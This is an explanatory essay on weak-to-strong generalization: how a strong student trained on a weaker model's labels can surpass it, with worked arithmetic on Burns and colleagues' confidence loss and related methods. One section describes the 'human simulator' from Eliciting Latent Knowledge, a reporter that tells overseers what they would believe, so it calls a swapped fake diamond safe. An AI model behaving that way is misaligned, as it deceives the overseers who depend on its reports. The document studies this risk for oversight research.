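# Using a strong model's confident disagreement with weak labels when no true labels exist

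## Learning from a teacher that knows less than the student

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model (the student) trains on the answers of a less capable one (the teacher) and ends up more accurate than the teacher. The teacher's answers are called weak labels, and some of them are wrong. The student can only be more accurate than its teacher if it disagrees with some of these labels. One family of methods encourages this by rewarding the student for keeping to its own confident predictions where they contradict the labels. Whether that helps depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees, and in the situations where people would most want such a method, nobody has the correct answers to check against.

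Most training of AI models relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, human raters compare the model's responses and training reinforces the ones they prefer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the raters can no longer tell which responses are better. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of code so complicated that no person could reliably judge whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. In 2023 this was mostly a worry about future systems. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, already describe models that sometimes surpass people on complex tasks, so that reliable human labels are becoming scarce. People can still label these tasks, but some of the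 labels will be wrong and nobody will know which.

### The three-model experiment

It is better to study the supervision of superhuman models before they exist than to wait and watch people fail at it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI states the question as "can small models supervise large models?"

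The experiment uses standard pieces of model training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text and picks up a great deal of general knowledge on the way. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples, to fit the model to one task. A label on a yes-or-no task can be hard (1 or 0) or soft, meaning a probability such as 0.7 for "yes". Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how badly a prediction fits a label. If the label is y and the student gives probability f to "yes", the loss is

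−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f).

With a hard label of 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when f is 0.9 and 2.30 when f is 0.1, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest at f = 0.7. A student that minimized this loss on every possible input would therefore make predictions that match its teacher's labels.

The last term is calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right. An accurate model is not necessarily calibrated, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that confidence signals often assign high trust to confident errors.

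For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public benchmarks into yes-or-no tasks with balanced classes, so that guessing scores 50%. For instance, a multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They then split each training set in half.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half with ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This is the teacher.
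2. The teacher labelled the second half, and its probabilities became the weak labels. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on these, which gives the student.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

The researchers then scored all three models against ground truth on the same test. The only correct benchmark labels the student trained on were those the teacher happened to get right. The researchers checked ground-truth scores many times while developing their methods, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

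Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher).

The performance gap recovered is 0 when the student only matches its teacher, 1 when training on weak labels works as well as training on correct ones, and negative when the student does worse than its teacher.

PGR is convenient but easy to over-read, because it gives the student credit for what it could do before training. In one comparison by Uzunoğlu and colleagues on multiple-choice benchmarks, the teacher scored 43.1% and the student scored 65.1% with no fine-tuning. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 69.3%, compared with 73.8% for training on ground truth. That gives a PGR of 0.85, but the untrained student would already have had 0.72. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a different measure that starts from the untrained student's score.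 By that measure, the weak labels recovered 48% of the improvement that ground-truth training gave.

The strong ceiling is not really an upper limit either. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a teacher with 70%, can reach 75%. They attribute the gain to the two models having partly different knowledge. Averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students trained with the confidence-based objective of Burns and colleagues improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing their teachers' 79.2%. Training on ground truth gave 86.3%.

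Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by which model had been right. Where the teacher was wrong and the ground-truth model right, the weakly trained student answered 71.9% correctly, which imitation cannot explain. Where the teacher was right and the ground-truth model wrong, the student still got 42.2%. They attribute this to knowledge passed on from the teacher, though some of it may be noise, since a guess on a two-way question is right half the time. They estimate that combining both kinds of knowledge could give 89.2% accuracy, about three points above the supposed ceiling.

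### What a disagreement is worth

On a two-class task there is an exact way to say when departing from the teacher pays. Let D be the disagreement rate, the share of examples on which student and teacher answer differently. Let q be the student's win share, the fraction of those disagreements in which the student is right. With only two possible answers, whenever the two models differ exactly one of them is right. Where they agree they are right or wrong together, so those examples add the same amount to both accuracies. What remains is Dq for the student and D(1 − q) for the teacher, and therefore

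student accuracy − teacher accuracy = Dq − D(1 − q) = D(2q − 1).

Suppose the teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student disagrees with it on 20. The table shows what happens for two values of q.

| Of 100 questions | q = 0.9 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 58 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 22 |
| Only the student right | 18 | 8 |
| Only the teacher right | 2 | 12 |
| Student's accuracy | 86% | 66% |

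With a strong ceiling of 90%, the first student has a PGR of (86 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.8. The second has a PGR of −0.2. The two students disagree with the teacher equally often, and the whole difference lies in who was right. Disagreement helps only if the student wins more than half of it. (With three or more classes both models can be wrong in different ways, and the condition becomes that the student wins more disagreements than the teacher does.)

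As Burns and colleagues point out, complete agreement means a PGR of zero, so a student has to disagree with its teacher to improve. But a method that produces more disagreement is not necessarily better. If a method pushes the student at 86% to disagree on 10 more questions and the student wins 4 of them, it gains 4 answers, loses 6 and drops to 84%. Its overall win share still looks good at 22 out of 30, or 73%, but the relevant figure is the win share among the disagreements the method adds, which is only 4 out of 10.

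Running both models and counting their disagreements gives D, but q can't be measured without ground truth. Even a known gain in accuracy would not determine q by itself, since a gain of 3.3 points could come from a D of 10% with q near 0.67 or a D of 33% with q at 0.55. A rough estimate of the teacher's accuracy does put a bound on q. A teacher that is right 70% of the time makes only 30 errors in 100 questions, so a student that disagrees on more than 60 must be wrong in most of those disagreements. In practice, students disagree far less than that, so the bound is of little use.

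Two methods partly get around this problem. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, proved that in the two-class case the predictions of several classifiers can be enough to estimate each one's accuracy without labels. Their proof assumes that the classifiers err independently. A student trained on its teacher's labels is unlikely to meet that assumption, because it has probably learned some of the teacher's mistakes. Adding outside models may not help, since Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of different developers' models grow more alike as the models become more capable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict which weak labels are correct from the teacher's internal activations. Students trained on the labels it predicts are correct perform nearly as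 well as students trained on ground truth, and sometimes equally well. However, the network has to be trained on correct labels from a related dataset, so the method suits tasks for which such a dataset exists.

When neither route is available, a method needs some other reason to expect a high q. For confidence methods, the reason is that a pretrained student already has a good grasp of the task, so its confident answers are mostly right.

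### Older ways of trusting a model's own predictions

Researchers used a model's own predictions as training data long before superhuman students became a concern. They originally did this to reduce the amount of labelling needed. In semi-supervised learning, a few examples have correct labels and most have none, and the aim is to learn from the unlabelled examples too.

*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) added a term to the training objective that rewards confident, low-entropy predictions on unlabelled examples. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The method works if the classes form separate clusters. A boundary that cuts through a cluster leaves many examples near it with uncertain predictions, so lowering the entropy pushes the boundary into the empty space between clusters.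 If the classes overlap, unlabelled examples are much less informative. Grandvalet and Bengio acknowledged this dependence, writing that "no positive statement can be made without distributional assumptions".

One of their tests is directly relevant to the problem of the hidden q. They built artificial data in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, which violates the method's assumption and is its worst case. The method did no harm because they chose the weight of the entropy term by cross-validation, comparing candidate settings on held-out labelled examples. This led to a weight close to zero, which effectively turned the method off. Someone who has only weak labels can't run the same check, because it requires correct labels.

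Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, simplified the idea by training the network on the class to which it currently assigns the highest probability for an unlabelled example, as if that class were the true label. The weight on these pseudo-labels starts at zero and rises slowly, so that the network's predictions have little effect on training while they are still poor. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with 600 labelled images, pseudo-labels cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee argued that the procedure amounts to entropy minimisation, since training on the most probable class pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats Lee's paper as the first use of the technique in deep learning for vision, and most later semi-supervised techniques as improvements on it.

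The nearest ancestor of the methods in this field is a paper about labels that exist but are partly wrong. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, replaced each training target with a mixture:

target = β × given label + (1 − β) × the model's own prediction.

The training target can include the model's prediction as a probability or as its single top choice. If the label is 0, the model's top choice is 1 and the label's weight β is 0.8, the model trains towards 0.2 instead of 0, which reduces the penalty for contradicting the label. The rationale is that a wrong label will usually conflict with what the model has learned from similar examples. Reed and colleagues describe this as giving the learner a justification to "disagree" with a label. They also warn that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional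 agent".

### What changed in 2023

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on this work, and their own method, the confidence loss, belongs to the same line of research. But they studied a different problem. In most earlier work with teachers and students, the teacher was at least comparable to the student, as *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also notes. Some earlier students were as capable as their teachers or more so, but they started from random weights and had some ground truth to learn from. Burns and colleagues started from a student with extensive pretraining and gave it a far weaker teacher. They compare the gap to that between a third-grade supervisor and a twelfth-grade pupil.

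A weak model's errors also differ from the uniform noise assumed in much of the work on noisy labels, where every label has the same chance of being flipped. If 30% of labels flip at random, the majority label in any large group of similar examples is still right, and the flips contain no pattern to learn. A weak model's errors depend on the example. A small model might misread nearly every sentence with a double negative, which would make the majority label for that group wrong. A student that follows the labels closely will learn the mistake as though it were part of the task.

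A student's training loss rewards fitting the teacher's labels, so it is not obvious why the student would do anything but imitate the teacher. Burns and colleagues expect that plain fine-tuning with unlimited training data would lead to perfect imitation. They explain the gains with limited data by arguing that the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities to apply, not teach it the task. Labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that. Theorists have since proposed other mechanisms. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity in the student, heavier regularization (penalties that keep a model simple) and stopping the training early. It adds a mechanism for linear regression, in which a student with a limited number of weakly labelled examples cannot reproduce its teacher exactly.

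### The human simulator

The danger is that a student with enough capacity will learn to imitate its teacher instead of learning the task. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this failure in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, two years before the experiments. They imagine an AI that operates the SmartVault, a high-security building, to protect a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any given plan. The owners cannot follow the more complicated plans, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.

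Two different reporters would do well in that training, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. They give the same answers on simple scenes, but if a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

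If the human labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same training loss and it is unclear which one training will produce. Mistakes favor the simulator, because it reproduces each wrong label while the translator is penalized for being right. Weak supervision contains many such mistakes. A perfect simulator of the teacher has a D of zero and a PGR of zero, but it would score perfectly on any check against the teacher's labels. Its confidence would not reveal the problem either, since a model can be very sure of what its teacher would say.

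Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the three-model experiment probably understates this danger. Models trained on enormous amounts of human writing are likely to be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so they may have found it unusually hard to imitate the teacher. The pretraining text also contains a good deal of human discussion of tasks like those in the benchmarks, so the students had probably already seen good answers to similar questions. On a problem that no person has solved, the student's knowledge might be harder to bring out, and its confident disagreements might be right less often.

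## How the confidence loss works, step by step

Plain fine-tuning penalizes a student whenever it disagrees with a weak label, even if the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the intended task without copying the teacher's mistakes, so they added a term to the training loss, called an auxiliary confidence loss, that reinforces the student's own predictions.

On a yes-or-no task, let f be the probability the student gives to "yes" and let w be the weak label. Let h be the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. If CE(f, y) stands for the cross-entropy between a prediction f and a label y, the loss on one example is

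L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, h).

The weight α sets how much the student trains on its own answers instead of the teacher's weak labels. At α = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, and at α = 1 the student would train only on its own answers.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so averaging the two losses gives the same result as averaging the two labels first:

L = CE(f, m), where m = (1 − α) w + α h.

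Reed and colleagues proposed this mixed target for noisy labels in 2014; here, a weak model supplies the labels. This form is easier to reason about because the student trains towards a single number.

### A worked disagreement

A model computes its probability from a raw score z, called the logit, through f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If h counts as a constant, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is simply

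dL/dz = f − m.

Training moves the logit against the gradient, so f falls when it is above the target and rises when it is below. The code that Burns and colleagues released also treats h as a constant, by blocking any gradient through the hardened prediction.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, so the teacher leans towards "no", and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's hardened prediction is 1.

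| α | Target m | Gradient f − m | Effect on the student's 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.50 | Falls towards 0.30, so the answer changes to "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 | Falls towards 0.65, so the answer stays "yes" |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.025 | Rises towards 0.825 |

In the last row the student becomes slightly more confident, even though the teacher's label contradicts it.

### When a weak label can still overturn an answer

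The same arithmetic shows how large α must be to guarantee that the student keeps its answer. This is an illustration, not a published theorem. It assumes that the threshold stays at 0.5 and that the student fits each example separately, so its prediction matches the target.

If the student answers "yes", then h = 1, and it keeps that answer as long as the target is above 0.5:

(1 − α) w + α > 0.5, which means w > (0.5 − α) / (1 − α).

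At α = 0, any weak label below 0.5 overturns a student's "yes". The label has to be below 0.375 at α = 0.2 and below about 0.17 at α = 0.4. At α = 0.5 the bound reaches zero. Even a completely certain "no" from the teacher then only pulls the student down to the threshold, so no weak label can overturn the answer when α is 0.5 or higher. The same holds for a student that answers "no", with the labels reversed.

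This condition does not depend on the student's probability f. A prediction of 0.51 hardens to 1 just as a prediction of 0.99 does, and both get the same protection. So despite its name, the confidence loss protects all of the student's answers, not just the ones it was already confident about, and makes the student more confident in each.

Real training is less rigid than this because all examples share the same weights. Training on other questions can still change the model's answer to a question when that question's own label could not.

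### Why the weight starts at zero

Burns and colleagues raise α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. In the simplified picture, no single weak label can change a student's answer once α reaches 0.5, which happens after about 13% of training for the largest students and 20% for the others. In the worked example, the weak label of 0.3 can change the student's answer only while α is below about 0.29, which is the first 8% of training for the largest students and the first 11% for the others.

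The warm-up matters because a pretrained model has not yet learned which task it is meant to do. Burns and colleagues replaced each language model's output layer with a two-output layer initialized from the model's weights for the characters "0" and "1". The student's first predictions therefore depend on which character the model rates as more likely to come next in the text, which may have little to do with the task. In the released code, the new layer instead starts at zero, so the first prediction is 0.5 on every example. If α began at 0.5, the student would lock in answers before it had learned what the task was.

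A small α at the start lets the weak labels show the student which task is intended. With film reviews, for example, the labels might show that the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, not whether the review gives away the ending. Once the student has identified the task, a larger α lets it keep its own answers on examples the teacher mislabels.

The warm-up lasts for only the first 20% of training. Burns and colleagues trained on language tasks for two passes through the data, so the warm-up ends 40% of the way through the first pass. When the student first trains on the remaining 60% of the examples, α is already at its maximum. The student's answers on those examples come from pretraining and from training on the earlier examples, and the weak labels for those remaining examples do little to change them.

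Nothing in the loss depends on ground truth, so the worked example would run the same way if the correct answer were "no". A student that is weak at the task therefore keeps its own errors and grows more confident in them. Burns and colleagues found that the loss performed slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for their smaller students. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, the loss mostly worked as intended. On the language tasks, the student agreed with its teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

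Choosing a maximum for α therefore means guessing the student's win share. Giving the largest students a higher maximum makes sense if they are right more often when they disagree with the weak labels, but someone with only weak labels would have to assume that they are.

The released code follows a different schedule from the paper. In the code, α climbs only to 0.05 over the first 10% of training and then jumps to 0.5, so the student goes from almost pure imitation to the full weight on the confidence term in a single step. According to the code's documentation, its settings differ from the paper's but the results are qualitatively similar. The difference could still matter for later work such as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which uses the "original implementation" of the confidence loss as a baseline for newer image and language models. A comparison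 that uses the code's default settings tests the jump rather than the paper's gradual rise.

### Setting the threshold from the batch

With a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 used so far, a student that trains on its own answers can drift into giving the same answer to everything. Suppose a batch (the group of examples the model processes before each update) has four examples, and the student's predictions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. All four harden to 1. The self-training part of the gradient, f − h, is then −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, which adds up to −1.0. Every logit rises, so the student leans further towards "yes", and later batches can repeat the effect. A student that answers "yes" to every question with complete certainty has a self-training loss of zero, so that term would not correct it.

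Burns and colleagues avoid this by choosing the threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the examples count as positive. In the example, the threshold falls between 0.7 and 0.8, and the hardened predictions become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The gradients are now −0.1, −0.2, +0.7 and +0.6, which add up to +1.0. The overall lean towards "yes" shrinks, while the two higher predictions still rise and the two lower ones fall. The hardened predictions now depend on how the student ranks the examples in the batch, so a general bias towards one answer no longer affects them.

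The batch threshold also changes the lock-in calculation. The student gives the third example a probability of 0.7. If its teacher does too, the target at α = 0.5 is 0.35, because the hardened prediction is 0. The loss then pushes the student towards "no" even though both models favoured "yes". This is a sensible correction if the student says "yes" too often, but a mistake if the batch really contains more than two positive examples.

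The method therefore assumes a known class balance. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so marking half the examples as positive was right overall. They used batches of 32, and a random batch from a balanced dataset is on average about two examples away from an even split. Even a student that ranked every example perfectly would therefore get about two wrong targets per batch, which is tolerable. On a task where only 10% of the correct answers are "yes", a typical batch has about three positive examples, but the rule would mark 16 as positive, so at least 13 of those targets would be wrong.

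For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the share from the teacher's predictions. Their released code does this by averaging the weak labels in the batch. If the average is 0.25, only the 0.9 in the example hardens to 1. This removes the assumption of an even split, but a teacher that answers "yes" too often will pass that bias to the student through the threshold, even if the student ranks the examples well.

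EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Its training code handled one example at a time, so the median would have been that example's own prediction. EleutherAI instead used the median of the last 32 predictions.

Burns and colleagues report that balancing had little or no effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but made a significant difference in a few settings. Collapse apparently could happen but was uncommon, at least for large pretrained students on tasks with balanced classes.

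### Other ways of rewarding confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler penalties that push the student's probability p away from 0.5 without hardening it. One is −(p − 0.5)², which is lowest when p is 0 or 1. Another is the entropy of the prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), the quantity that Grandvalet and Bengio minimised in 2004. (The paper prints the entropy formula with the opposite sign, which would push predictions towards 0.5.)

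The three terms act on different predictions. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the logit towards the student's current answer when the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are equal.

| Student's probability | Hardened prediction | Entropy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The entropy and squared penalties hardly affect a student that is close to undecided, so the weak label has most of the influence on those predictions. The hardened term pushes hardest on the same predictions. Burns and colleagues found that the gentler penalties generally did worse than the main confidence loss in fine-tuning, although they seem safer because a nearly undecided prediction is little reason to override the weak label. They did help in early tests with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained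 on a fixed model's internal activations. The penalties gave poor results when one class was much more common than the other, or without the balancing step.

The main method depends on hardening. EleutherAI points out that if the student's raw probability replaces h, the extra term becomes the entropy penalty. This holds only if the gradient passes through both copies of the probability. If the copy in the target is treated as a constant, as h is in the released code, the gradient becomes (1 − α)(f − w), and the student moves toward the weak label just as in plain fine-tuning, but more slowly.

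A further variant multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student at 0.8, "yes" gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and "no" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the target is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This variant takes the student's confidence into account. For a student at 0.99, the target is about 0.977, so the gradient is only 0.013, compared with 0.69 in plain fine-tuning. However, the target always lies on the teacher's side of the student's prediction, so enough training on that example would switch even a confident student to the teacher's answer. A confident student keeps its answer because training ends before that happens.

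In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the product version consistently beat plain fine-tuning but performed poorly compared with the main loss. Replacing the product with the geometric mean of the probabilities did not improve results. They still considered the product version promising for text generation tasks, because it does not need a threshold computed from the rest of the batch.

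### Letting the weight vary from example to example

A fixed α gives every disagreement the same treatment, and somebody has to choose its value. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight that the student's own predictions determine. Their loss for image classifiers is

L = (1 − β(x)) CE(f, w) + β(x) CE(f, h),

β(x) = exp(CE(f, h)) / [exp(CE(f, h)) + exp(CE(f, h_w))],

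where x is the image, h is the student's top class and h_w is the teacher's. They intended the student to rely on its own prediction when it is confident and on the teacher's otherwise.

The formula as printed does the opposite. Cross-entropy with a hard label is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to that class, so the weight simplifies to

β(x) = p_teacher / (p_student + p_teacher),

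where p_student is the probability the student gives to its own top class and p_teacher is the probability the student gives to the teacher's top class. If the two models agree, β is 0.5. If the student gives 0.8 to its own answer and 0.2 to the teacher's, β is 0.2, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it falls to 0.01. The more confidently the student disagrees, the less weight its own answer gets. In the worked example with a weak label of 0.3, the target would be 0.44 and the student would give up its answer. Minus signs in the exponents would produce the behaviour that the paper describes, with β at 0.8 and a target of 0.86. In that version β could never be less than 0.5, so a single weak label could not overturn an answer at any stage of training.

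This uncertainty about the formula makes the results harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues trained five pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, using only the teacher's labels. The adaptive loss beat the fixed-weight loss in all five pairs, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and beat plain training on the teacher's probabilities by 0.2 to 1.4 points. In the pair with the widest gap between teacher and student, the teacher's accuracy was 66.85% and the student reached 80.43% when trained on ground truth. The same student reached 73.32% with plain training on the teacher's probabilities, 74.48% with the fixed-weight loss and 74.67% with the adaptive loss, so most of its advantage over the teacher came without any confidence term.

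On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the adaptive loss beat the fixed-weight loss by only 0.13 points. Guo and colleagues also claim that their students surpass models fine-tuned on the full labelled data, but those students were trained on both ground truth and the teacher's predictions. Students trained on weak labels alone scored below those trained on ground truth in every CIFAR-100 pair and on ImageNet.

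A more useful advantage may be that the adaptive loss needs less tuning. Guo and colleagues varied α between 0.1 and 0.9 in the fixed-weight method, and varied the temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme, in the adaptive method. Accuracy changed more in the fixed-weight method. Without ground truth, nobody can check which value of α works best, so a method that is less sensitive to its settings is worth having even if its best result is barely higher.

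### From two classes to free text

The confidence loss is hard to apply to generating text, which is most of what people want from language models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of many thousands. The batch threshold has no obvious counterpart here, because no one knows in advance what share of the tokens should be a given word. Burns and colleagues state that their balancing method is practical only with a small number of classes, and they list complicated writing tasks as future work.

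Disagreement is also harder to define. Two answers can share hardly any words and both be right, or differ in one word that makes one of them wrong. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, the student predicts each token given the teacher's text up to that point. Suppose the teacher writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a city on the coast. The student may disagree at "Sydney", but its next prediction has to continue the teacher's sentence. Hardening that prediction reinforces the student's best continuation of a wrong answer rather than the answer it would have written by itself.

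Soft labels are harder to use because teacher and student often split text into tokens differently, so the teacher's probabilities don't line up with the student's tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, and they first compute the teacher's probability for each whole word. If the teacher splits "hello" into two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the word gets 0.72. They then assign probabilities to the student's tokens that multiply to 0.72, with lower values for tokens the student is less confident about. If the student also splits the word into two tokens and is equally confident about both, each gets about 0.85. The probabilities of all other tokens come from rescaling the student's own predictions. The weak label therefore already includes some of the student's predictions before the confidence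 loss adds more.

Cui and colleagues tested the loss on both kinds of task with five small teachers. It raised the average PGR for all five on yes-or-no science questions. Their writing task was slot filling, in which the model picks out details from a user's request, such as the name of a restaurant. The loss lowered the average PGR on slot filling for four of the five teachers, including one that fell from 0.30 to 0.15 and another that fell from 0 to −0.25.

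These numbers are very noisy. The teachers scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on the slot-filling measure and the strong ceiling was 0.75, so a small change in the student's score makes a large difference to PGR. The loss seemed to help with only one teacher, and PGR for that teacher without the loss averaged −0.07 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.72. When Cui and colleagues combined all five teachers with a Bayesian method, which estimates a distribution over the teachers' labels, adding the confidence term raised PGR from 0.63 to 0.67, a difference well within the variation between runs.

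## Benchmark experiments that compare the student with held-back true labels

The three-model experiment can measure how often a student is right when it disagrees with the weak labels, because true labels are available for scoring. Burns and colleagues ran it on a large scale in 2023. Their teachers and students were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. All of them shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4 was the largest, and the smallest used roughly ten million times less computing power. The paper describes some of the small models as "GPT-2-level", but GPT-2 itself is not in the series.

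Burns and colleagues used 22 yes-or-no language tasks, ranging from ethics to sentiment analysis, as well as chess puzzles and reward modelling. In a chess puzzle, the model reads the moves of a game so far and writes the best next move. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, and the student trained on the teacher's answers to another 50,000. A reward model predicts which of two responses a human rater will prefer, and its predictions are then used to train an assistant. For this task, they used the private OpenAI data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Reward modelling is the task closest to the method's intended use, because reward models bring human judgement into an assistant's training.

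### What plain fine-tuning recovers

Students trained on weak labels alone beat their teachers in almost every setting. The share of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student and the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
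| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | No clear improvement |

The chess result is worse than its near-zero PGR suggests. GPT-4's pretraining data included many chess games, so the larger models could solve puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker teachers scored lower after fine-tuning than before. PGR doesn't show this loss because it ignores the student's score before fine-tuning.

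### The confidence loss on language tasks

Adding the confidence loss helped most where the gap between teacher and student was widest. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR over the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole performance gap. Burns and colleagues describe GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level teacher as performing close to GPT-3.5's level on these tasks.

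The size of the improvement from the confidence loss depends on the baseline. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports in its introduction that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels without the loss. Compared with that baseline, the improvement is about 0.3 of the gap rather than 0.55.

The loss did slightly worse than plain training for the smaller students, and it helped little when teacher and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. This pattern makes sense if the extra disagreements help only when the student knows the task well.

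Knowing which tasks the loss failed on might show what kind of knowledge the student needs. The paper lists the 22 datasets but, for confidentiality, replaces their names with numbers in the plots. Readers can see that the loss lowered accuracy on a particular task, but they can't tell whether the task was about ethics or grammar.

### Chess and reward modelling needed other methods

The large gains from the confidence loss are all on language tasks. On chess, Burns and colleagues made progress with bootstrapping, which replaces one large step from teacher to student with several small ones. A small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels a fresh set for the next. The experiment used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

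Bootstrapping suits chess because plain training there worked best across small gaps between teacher and student. Accuracy levelled off as the student grew when training used a single step, but it kept rising with bootstrapping, and the largest students gained the most. In early tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling, where small gaps had no such advantage.

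For reward modelling, the best method was further ordinary language-model training on the ChatGPT conversations. The student learned to predict the text of all the responses without seeing which ones the raters preferred. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Stopping the later training on weak labels at the best point raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point required true labels.

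### Where the additional disagreements fall

Burns and colleagues also examined how the confidence loss changes what the student learns. In reward modelling with a wide gap between teacher and student, the student's accuracy on new examples rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data. Overfitting usually means memorizing training examples, which tends to take several passes. This student had seen each example at most once, so it could not have been memorizing them and was instead learning regular patterns in the teacher's mistakes.

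A researcher with true labels can stop training when the student's performance on them peaks. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end. It was also about 0.10 higher than stopping when the student best matched the weak labels on held-out examples, a method that needs no true labels. For the widest gaps between the weak and strong models, stopping on true labels beat stopping on weak labels by 0.15 with plain training but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss therefore reduces the disadvantage of a real user, who has no true labels to show when performance peaks.

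The more direct evidence is how often the student agrees with its teacher (1 − D, where D is the disagreement rate). After plain fine-tuning, this agreement rate was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if the student shares some of the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 86, at least 16 of those shared answers are wrong.

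With the confidence loss, the student agreed less with the teacher, mainly on questions the teacher had got wrong. The numbers in this table are invented, but they illustrate why it matters on which questions agreement falls.

| Of 100 questions | Plain training | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Student agrees where the teacher is right (70 questions) | 65 | 64 |
| Student agrees where the teacher is wrong (30 questions) | 21 | 12 |
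| Disagreement rate D | 14% | 24% |
| Student's win share q | 9 of 14, or 64% | 18 of 24, or 75% |
| Student's accuracy | 74% | 82% |

The loss adds a net ten disagreements. The student gains nine correct answers and loses one, so both D and q go up. If it instead gained one and lost nine, its accuracy would drop to 66%. Someone without true labels would see agreement fall from 86% to 76% in either case.

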